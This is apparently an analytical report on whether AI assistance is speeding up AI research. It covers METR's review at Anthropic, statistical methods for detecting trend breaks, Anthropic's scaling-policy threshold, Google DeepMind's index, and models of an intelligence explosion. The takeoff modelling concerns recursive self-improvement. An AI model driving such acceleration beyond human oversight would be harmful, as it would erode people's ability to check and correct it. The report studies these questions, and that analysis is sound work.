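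### From a test to a laboratory

Before an agent starts any of these tests, people have already picked a worthwhile problem, written a baseline and built a way to score progress. In a company, researchers spend much of their time on those tasks. Agents there also have to compete with other projects for chips, and an improvement that works in a small test may disappear in a large training run.

AI agents' time horizons could be much shorter on companies' internal work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with estimates for the same models based on METR's benchmark. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the estimates, which Naam derived from ECI scores,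 and from differences in how the companies define a task.

The tests can also understate AI's contribution, because they leave out people and agents working together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with agents. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

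Developers in METR's earlier trial held back the work that AI helps with most. Participants in the pilot could not do this because they all did the same task. None of them had to work without AI. But the pilot measures only how much better one model is than another, and only on a task that is easy to score.

Finding the effect on a laboratory's progress would take a larger experiment. The random assignment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest could cover both AI access and computing. A company might give half its teams an older model and, separately, give half of them twice as many chips. After six months it would re-test every team's improvements at a common scale. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the pace of algorithmic progress:

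| | Usual number of chips | Twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Newest model | 1.35 | 2.10 |

With the older model, doubling the number of chips raises the pace by 40 percent, which implies an exponent of about 0.49 for experimental compute. If the newest model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast, as in the pilot, its 35 percent gain implies a labour exponent of about 0.51. Existing estimates of the labour exponent range from about 0.25 to 0.7. The table would also show how much a shortage of chips limits the gain from AI. In this example, the newest model raises the pace by 35 percent with the usual number of chips and by 50 percent with twice as many.

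Few companies have enough teams for this experiment. If progress typically varied by about 40 percent between teams, a company would need around 28 teams with each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 35 percent gain. Detecting that AI helps more when chips are plentiful would take about 450 teams in each of the four groups. Having teams switch conditions every few months would reduce these numbers, because the company could compare each team with itself. However, teams would carry what they had learned from one period into the next.

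Teams in the same company also share code and discoveries. If the teams with the newest model find a better training method and everyone adopts it, the difference between the groups will shrink and the experiment will understate AI's contribution. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by looking at the whole company's progress, but it had no comparison group with which to isolate AI's effect.

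## How soon would a real change of pace be visible?

Without a comparison group, an analyst has to compare AI progress with its own past. Detecting a change this way takes time, because new models appear irregularly and their scores scatter around any trend.

An invented index gives a sense of the wait. It has been rising by 15 points a year. Ten models appear each year, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of them land within 3 points of it. Then the pace increases. The analyst fits a new line to the models that have come out since and compares its slope with the old one. The standard error of the new slope, which is the typical size of the error in it, is:

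standard error = √(12σ² ÷ (mT³))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of models a year and T is the number of years since the change. T is cubed because a longer wait brings more models and also spreads them over a longer period, which makes the slope easier to measure. Analysts often take a difference of two standard errors as a sign that a change is real. With D for the increase in the slope, the difference reaches that size when:

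T = (48σ² ÷ (mD²))^(1/3)

If the pace rises to 22.5 points a year, D is 7.5 and T is 0.92 years, or about eleven months. If the pace doubles to 30, the wait is about seven months.

Having thirty models a year instead of ten would shorten the eleven months only to about eight. Halving the scatter would shorten them to about seven.

### What makes the wait longer

The formula assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, knows when the pace changed, and has models whose errors are independent of one another. Even then, the odds of success at eleven months are only about even. Two standard errors is the average result at that point, so the measured difference will be smaller about half the time. Here is how the waits change when one condition changes at a time:

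| Condition | Rise to 22.5 points a year | Rise to 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 11 months | 7 months |
| The old trend comes from only one year of models | 18 months | 7 months |
| The analyst doesn't know the date and requires three standard errors | 14 months | 9 months |
| Ten models carry as much information as five independent ones | 14 months | 9 months |
| The analyst wants an 80 percent chance of detection | 14 months | 9 months |

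An analyst who doesn't know when the pace changed will try many dates and keep the one that makes the change look largest. Chance alone can produce a large apparent change that way, so the analyst needs a stricter standard of evidence. Testing again after every release creates the same problem.

Errors in models' scores are correlated when one company tunes several models for the same tests. They are also correlated when an index has few benchmarks hard enough for the newest models, because a flaw in one benchmark then shifts all those models' scores together.

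With one year of old data, the old slope has a standard error of 3.3 points. An analyst who requires a rise of three standard errors, or 9.9 points, would never detect a rise of 7.5 points, however many new models appeared.

Real scores can be less scattered than the invented ones. In Epoch AI's data, the models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026 scattered around their trend by only about 1.2 points, although there were just seven or eight a year. With those figures, a 50% increase in pace would take about seven months to become visible, and a doubling about four. But the scatter is small partly because of selection, since disappointing models set no record and so are left out.

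### The break of 2024

The slope of capability trends has already changed once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight trend shapes to four measures of capability. The shapes included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential curve, and a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each shape to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve that fits past data well but forecasts badly.

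An accelerating trend did better than a steady one on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training for. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

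Several other accelerating curves also forecast well. The study is therefore good evidence that the pace increased, but it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two connected straight lines to the ECI scores of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Even with 20 months of data after the break, the 90 percent interval for the speedup ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

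AI assistance is an unlikely cause of the break, which came too early. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the break came at least 18 months before AI coding help became useful to researchers. OpenAI's usage figures fit this, since its median researcher was still spending almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026.

Reasoning models are a better explanation, although their timing doesn't fit perfectly either. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, puts the start of the faster time-horizon trend in February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first model with built-in reasoning, until that September, and several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

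The early date may be partly an artefact of the method. The analysis that found April 2024 forced its two lines to meet, but reasoning models seem to have brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. A fit that allows no jump has to bend earlier to compensate. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and on those lines reasoning models were already 4.7 points ahead when they first appeared in September 2024. Extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024, before there were any reasoning models. This doesn't explain the non-reasoning models on METR's faster trend, so something else may have contributed. Companies were also using reinforcement learning more heavily and letting models use more computation to answer each question.

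Popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because companies were expanding expensive training methods from very low starting levels. If that expansion runs out, the resulting slowdown could hide a speedup from AI assistance. For example, if progress from other sources slowed from 14 points a year to 10 while AI assistance added 4, the index would still rise by 14 points a year, and a test for a break would not detect one.

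### One jump or a steeper slope?

A single impressive model can look like a change of pace. In the invented index, suppose a one-off improvement lifts every later model by 5 points, while the slope stays at 15 points a year. An analyst who assumes that the trend's slope can change but its level can't jump will measure a pace of about 30 points a year after six months and 22.5 after a year. The error shrinks over time, but during the first year it is easy to mistake for a real acceleration.

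The formula above avoids this mistake by letting the new line start at any level, but this lengthens the waits. If the analyst could be sure there was no jump, the eleven-month wait would fall to about seven months, and the seven-month wait to about four.

This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic compared the slope of its index, the AECI, before and after a chosen break. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the break. The ratio was highest with the latest break, because that break came only two months before Mythos Preview. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have changed its score.

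Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations. They lead to different expectations for later models:

| Explanation | What later models should do |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with rivals | Return to the old trend |
| An unusually large increase in training compute | Stay ahead by a fixed amount, or improve slowly until the old trend catches up |
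| General skills that help AI agents with long tasks | Keep pulling ahead on agentic tasks, but less on other tests |
| AI assistance made the research faster | Keep improving at the faster pace, or speed up further as the tools get better |

Todd finds the first two most plausible. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it at about 161 on the public ECI, close to the industry's trend. Todd suggests the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. A reader commenting on the post offers the simpler explanation that both figures come from Anthropic's data, and that the second converts this data to Epoch's scale so that other companies' models can be included.

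If so, the two indices are consistent, and much of the jump was catching up to the industry trend. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below that trend in February. A score of 161 in April would have been about 1.5 points above it, well inside Epoch's 90 percent band of roughly 157 to 164 for a new model. Anthropic would have gained 3.7 points on the trend, including the 2.2 needed to reach it.

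The evidence for a larger training run is indirect. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, and Todd takes this as a sign that it was about five times as large. A company can't keep increasing model size that quickly.

Anthropic rejected AI assistance as the main cause. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the research details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

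Any AI help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so its score couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up research. In a February survey that Todd cites, the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6. By Redwood Research's rule, a true doubling would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, but making six months of progress in two would require it to be three times as fast.

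Later models also count against a lasting change, at least among public releases. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier AECI trend, but placed Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, only 1.0 point above it. That is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 was a less capable model and never advanced the frontier. The leading models on the public index are more informative. Here are Epoch AI's scores alongside what a doubled pace would have produced, starting from 161 in April:

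| Date | Old trend | Trend if the pace had doubled | Best released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 166 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 13 August 2026 | 164.5 | 171 | 162.5 (still Claude Fable 5) |

In June the result was still ambiguous, because the 90 percent interval for Fable 5 reached 165.8. By August the best score was more than 8 points below the doubled trend. The data cannot distinguish chance from a large training run, because the scores expected under the two explanations differ by only a point or two.

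### The delay before release

Public scores reflect research that is already several months old. In the earlier example of a company's release schedule, training took three months and testing another two. Even if the company started new training runs constantly, a faster pace of research would take five months to reach released models. Adding those five months to the waits for the invented index gives about 16 months for a 50% increase in pace and 12 for a doubling, before allowing for problems with the old trend, the date or the errors.

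People inside the company can check for a change much earlier. They can score a model as soon as its training finishes, without waiting for the two months of testing. They can also test many intermediate versions, but thirty of these provide less information than thirty separate models because they share so many strengths and weaknesses.

Internal dates also help identify the cause of a speedup. A new model can start to speed up research once staff have access to it, even before its release, so Anthropic's chart of its engineers' code output marks both the internal access and release dates for Mythos Preview. An analyst who knew only the release date could wrongly conclude that a speedup began before the model that caused it was available.

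METR had access to some of this evidence when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data on both released and unreleased models.

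## What have the AI companies and their outside assessors measured?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. A growth account of AI research needs these kinds of data.

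METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Donations fund its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, could decline individual requests and redact anything not already public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it worked from Anthropic's records and what staff said.

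Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This was an overall judgement, based partly on evidence METR could not publish.

### The benchmark estimate

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, then repeated the analysis with different choices:

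| Analysis | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for errors in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent interval) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty, because it ignores METR's choice of which models to include.

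The assumption about task difficulty matters because an index has to convert test scores into capability. Suppose a company's models solve 5 percent of a set of tasks one year, 15 percent the next and 35 percent the year after. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the pace of improvement has doubled. If their difficulty follows a bell curve, the pace has risen by only 7 percent, because the later models have reached the part of the range where most tasks lie, and an improvement of about the same size adds twice as many solved tasks. METR said that most of the alternatives it tried fit the data about equally well, so it is hard to tell a doubling from almost no change using benchmark data alone.

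The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. The ECI method estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two readings.

Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) puts the later trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If Anthropic had actually been gaining 21 points a year before October 2025, its current pace would be only 1.4 times as fast as before, and the lower estimate would be the better one.

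The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' high scores could then make hard benchmarks look easier than they are and Anthropic's recent gains look smaller. For example, if the estimated difficulty of a benchmark fell from 160 to 152, a model that solves half of it would lose 8 points. A year's gain of 29 points would shrink to 21, which is again 1.4 times the old pace, but here the higher estimate would be the better one. Testing every company's models on new, private tasks could help decide between the two readings. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also warned of the opposite bias, since overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the speedup.

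Part of the 1.9 could also come from the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace hasn't otherwise changed. The unreleased models make this much less likely. After a one-time jump, the measured speedup should shrink as more models come out, but the lowest of Anthropic's estimates in April was 1.86, and METR still found 1.9 six months later.

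A smaller jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less information than two separate models would.

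### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR, which had seen Anthropic's compute figures, confidently ruled out faster growth of training compute as the explanation. Outsiders can't check those figures, but some arithmetic makes the conclusion plausible. If training compute normally accounts for a third of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, its logarithm would have to grow four times as fast to double the overall pace by itself. A company whose training compute had been growing 4-fold each year would need 256-fold annual growth. For a speedup of only 1.3, 14-fold annual growth would be enough. That is less far-fetched, so at the low end of METR's range the conclusion depends more on Anthropic's private compute figures.

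Other possible explanations for the acceleration include more researchers, more experimental compute and new training methods. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that staff now tested far more ideas with AI's help. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

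If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. By Redwood Research's rule, that is roughly what would happen if Anthropic's research staff and experimental compute were both 30 percent larger than they would have been at their old growth rates, making algorithmic progress 1.3 times as fast. If both were 75 percent larger, overall progress without AI would be 1.5 times as fast, and AI could account for only half of the doubling.

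Readers can't do this calculation with Anthropic's real figures, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Even with those figures, the part left to explain could come partly from something other than AI, such as a better reinforcement learning method.

In a later addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that reinforcement learning may be the main explanation. Split by company, the public ECI shows that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's pace rose by about as much, but not until late 2025. If reasoning models had sped up the whole industry and AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, some company should be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. But each of the two companies had only one doubling, so Anthropic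 may simply have started training reasoning models at large scale later than OpenAI did.

The timing fits this explanation for the start of the acceleration. In late 2025 Anthropic's engineers were producing about 2.5 times as much code per person as before, and most of the rise to eight times came in 2026. The models available when the acceleration began were also based on research from some months earlier, when AI was even less useful.

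METR agrees that AI doesn't fully explain the pace of progress in late 2025, so it disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about what has kept the pace up since. If METR is right, the other factors must have faded while AI's contribution grew by roughly enough to replace them, because a single trend line still fits the whole year fairly well. This is possible, since one-off improvements do wear off, and with so few models the pace could have risen or fallen during the year without anyone being able to tell. But it would be something of a coincidence, and the evidence that might support it is not public.

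Other evidence supports METR's view only weakly. Anthropic's staff reported on average that AI made them about 12 times as fast, but METR gave this figure little weight because it came from informal Slack polls. The staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. They described early signs of AI working more autonomously on parts of model training, though it had not yet done major, high-impact training tasks by itself. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes them less likely to have been biased towards finding one.

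### What Anthropic redacted

METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Outsiders can still check part of the work. For example, dprkay fit new lines to METR's chart of AECI scores, which includes unreleased models. The cause of the acceleration is much harder to check. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether a shortage of chips or some other input is likely to limit further gains.

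Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together. The 80 percent estimate is therefore best read as well-informed opinion, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

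### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

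A threshold based on acceleration addresses one of METR's earlier criticisms. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more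 informative than "less than two".

METR's criticism is fair, because no method discussed so far could distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 46 percent chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough to justify saying without qualification that the factor was below 2.

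In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's published estimates rose over the following weeks. Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later system card for a Haiku model, compared with METR's 1.9. He attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to METR's inclusion of more unreleased models, and 1.7 is well within METR's interval, so these figures do not show that progress was getting faster from one month to the next.

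In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Based on METR's findings and the wording of the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

Cotra's reading is reasonable but uncertain, because METR may have used too low a baseline. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR noted that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025. If Anthropic had earlier sustained 18 points a year, for example, its current rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

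The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Progress on work that is hard to score could be slower.

Finally, it is unclear how the policy treats a speedup with several causes. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise and must double the pace of progress by itself, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast to qualify. On a looser reading, AI need only be the main cause of a doubling. The looser reading seems closer to the policy's purpose as a warning, since the policy requires only that the attribution be plausible.

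### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October, while METR was still working at Anthropic, that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) describes the evidence. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and more organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

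The index is more relevant evidence than the code figure, which measures automation. Automation and the pace of research don't necessarily change together. If AI cut the time for a code change from a day to an hour but a person still approved each one, research could speed up a good deal while the share of changes involving people stayed at 100 percent.

AI may have contributed to progress even though the index held steady. Discoveries may be getting harder to make, in which case AI could be maintaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed. This is one way to reconcile the October report with Koray Kavukcuoglu's statement in November that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's gains.

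The statement is weak evidence of a change in pace. Kavukcuoglu made it in an interview with the Financial Times. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu linked recursive self-improvement to both better models and a faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not four successive rounds of progress. Five weeks is also too short to measure a new trend. Kavukcuoglu did not suggest that the process runs by itself and said that people would continue to oversee it.

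### A difference in fact or in method?

AI may really have helped Anthropic more. A Google DeepMind employee who worked on model training told Axios that Google had not made agentic coding a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT (Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026)). If Google's researchers had weaker coding agents for much of the year, they probably gained less from them. But this is one employee's account, in an article mainly about morale.

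The methods differ too. METR included unreleased models and looked for a change of slope in October 2025. Google had one model, Argon, above a trend that it otherwise considered steady, and it attributed Argon's score to extra compute and investment. Anthropic was in a similar position in April, when Mythos Preview scored well above its trend and the company rejected AI assistance as the main cause. Only later models made a lasting acceleration look likely. Google's next few models will therefore be better evidence of its pace than Argon is.

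The two findings may not conflict. If Anthropic's true speedup is 1.2 or 1.3, near the bottom of METR's range, and Google's is 1.1, an assessor could reasonably call Google's speedup not significant. If Anthropic's is 2 or more, the gap between the companies is probably real.

A direct comparison would apply one index to both companies, using the same benchmarks and starting period and including unreleased models. It would date each model from when most staff could use it. METR had those dates for Anthropic's models. Without internal data from Google, the nearest substitute is to split the public ECI by company, as nostalgebraist did to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

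OpenAI's public scores show the doubling in 2024 but, on nostalgebraist's reading, no second one. The figures on agent use in OpenAI's September 2026 report measure an input to research, so they can't show whether its progress has since sped up again. They do suggest when to look for a speedup, because OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers until June 2026. If faster research takes about five months to reach released models, as in the earlier example, a speedup from heavy use of agents would not have begun to appear in OpenAI's public scores until November.

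## What do the measurements imply for takeoff speed?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before does not by itself imply a takeoff. The pace could stay at that level or fall back as discoveries get harder. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to outweigh the extra difficulty of making the next one.

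### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The first term is λ/β, the return to research from the growth account. The other two are elasticities.

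Suppose the product is 0.56, β is one, and the company adds no people or chips. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then slow the pace of progress by 26 percent, compared with 50 percent without any help from AI. AI would be speeding up the research, but not enough to stop progress from slowing. If the product were 1.2, each doubling would raise the pace by 15 percent.

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, the number of ECI points that one log unit of effective compute adds. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research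 about 15 percent more productive to meet the condition.

If algorithms are improving faster than assumed, this threshold changes by less than the return to research does. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return doubles, but each log unit must then be worth fewer ECI points. Otherwise, the index would be rising faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI observes. If training compute grows fourfold a year, matching those 14 points gives a threshold of about 18 percent when efficiency grows threefold and 13 percent when it grows tenfold.

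### How close is AI to the threshold?

Nobody has measured the middle term directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

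The fourfold figure also applies to researchers' labour, but research effort depends on experimental compute too. If labour accounts for half of research effort, the gain is only about 4 percent per point, and the product of the three terms is 0.28.

An average over 16 points could hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calibration also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. The uplifts that Anthropic's staff have reported at different times allow a crude check:

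| Models compared | Reported uplift | Gain in capability | Gain in researchers' output per point | Gain in effort per point if labour is half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 | none to 4-fold | 16 points | 9% | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 2-fold to 4-fold | about 6 points | 12% | 6% |
| Mythos Preview to internal models of October 2026 | 4-fold to 12-fold | about 14 points | 8% | 4% |

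The last row assumes that Anthropic's index rose at 29 points a year for six months, and that its points are equivalent to points on the public ECI. None of the rows reaches 15 percent, and they show no steady rise, though they come from informal polls that could easily miss one. The rows still illustrate that even a 12-fold uplift is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself, because capabilities were also rising quickly and the gain per point was not unusual.

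Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the middle term: multiply γ, the value of capability relative to extra inference compute, by inference's share of research spending. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3 and a share of 5 to 19 percent, each ECI point adds about 1 to 6 percent to research effort. To meet the condition, inference would have to be more than half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and even all of it would not be enough if γ is 0.15. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because the estimates of γ combine two older studies that used different tasks and models. The estimates may also understate the value of a model that can do work no number of weaker models could.

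In response to METR's report, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, raised estimates for every link in the loop (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The link from capability to research labour changed most, because labour had grown a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. That is about 30 points on Anthropic's old trend. A tenfold uplift over 30 points would be 8 percent per point, still about half the threshold.

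Davidson also points out that the finding is relevant even if AI didn't cause the speedup. If extra research labour wasn't the cause, and neither hiring nor experimental compute grew much faster than before, then progress must have come more easily than expected for a given amount of effort, which strengthens a different link in the argument. Overall, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

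### If AI did all the research

The loop would be stronger if AI could do all of a company's research, because better software would then expand the whole research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates the size of that workforce from OpenAI's computing capacity, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Agents use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

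It then models how fast progress would accelerate if compute and data never ran short. With A for software quality, the number of automated researchers is proportional to A, and:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total if the first takes 4.5 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

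The return to research is λ divided by β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on λ minus β. Here is the same calculation with other values:

| λ − β | Improvement in software needed for a tenfold pace | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18-fold | 10 months |
| 0.39 (the paper's estimate) | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion-fold | 5 years |
| 0 or less | | never |

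If λ and β were both half as large, the return would still be 1.39, but the acceleration would take nearly twice as long. An accurate estimate of their ratio would therefore show whether progress speeds up after full automation, but not how quickly. This is a serious limitation for growth accounting, which can estimate the ratio much more easily than the separate exponents.

Even the ratio is uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values below one, at which progress would fade. The ratio must eventually fall below one, because software cannot improve without limit. A 370-fold improvement may well be possible, but a 10-billion-fold one is much harder to believe.

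Training time could also slow takeoff. In the paper's model, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, companies would need to get most of the later gains by improving models they had already trained, or make training runs much shorter.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

The full-automation model leaves out experimental compute, which may be its most important omission. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* works out when growth could explode with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on how easily research labour can replace compute:

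| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share of research effort is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so discoveries make later ones easier |

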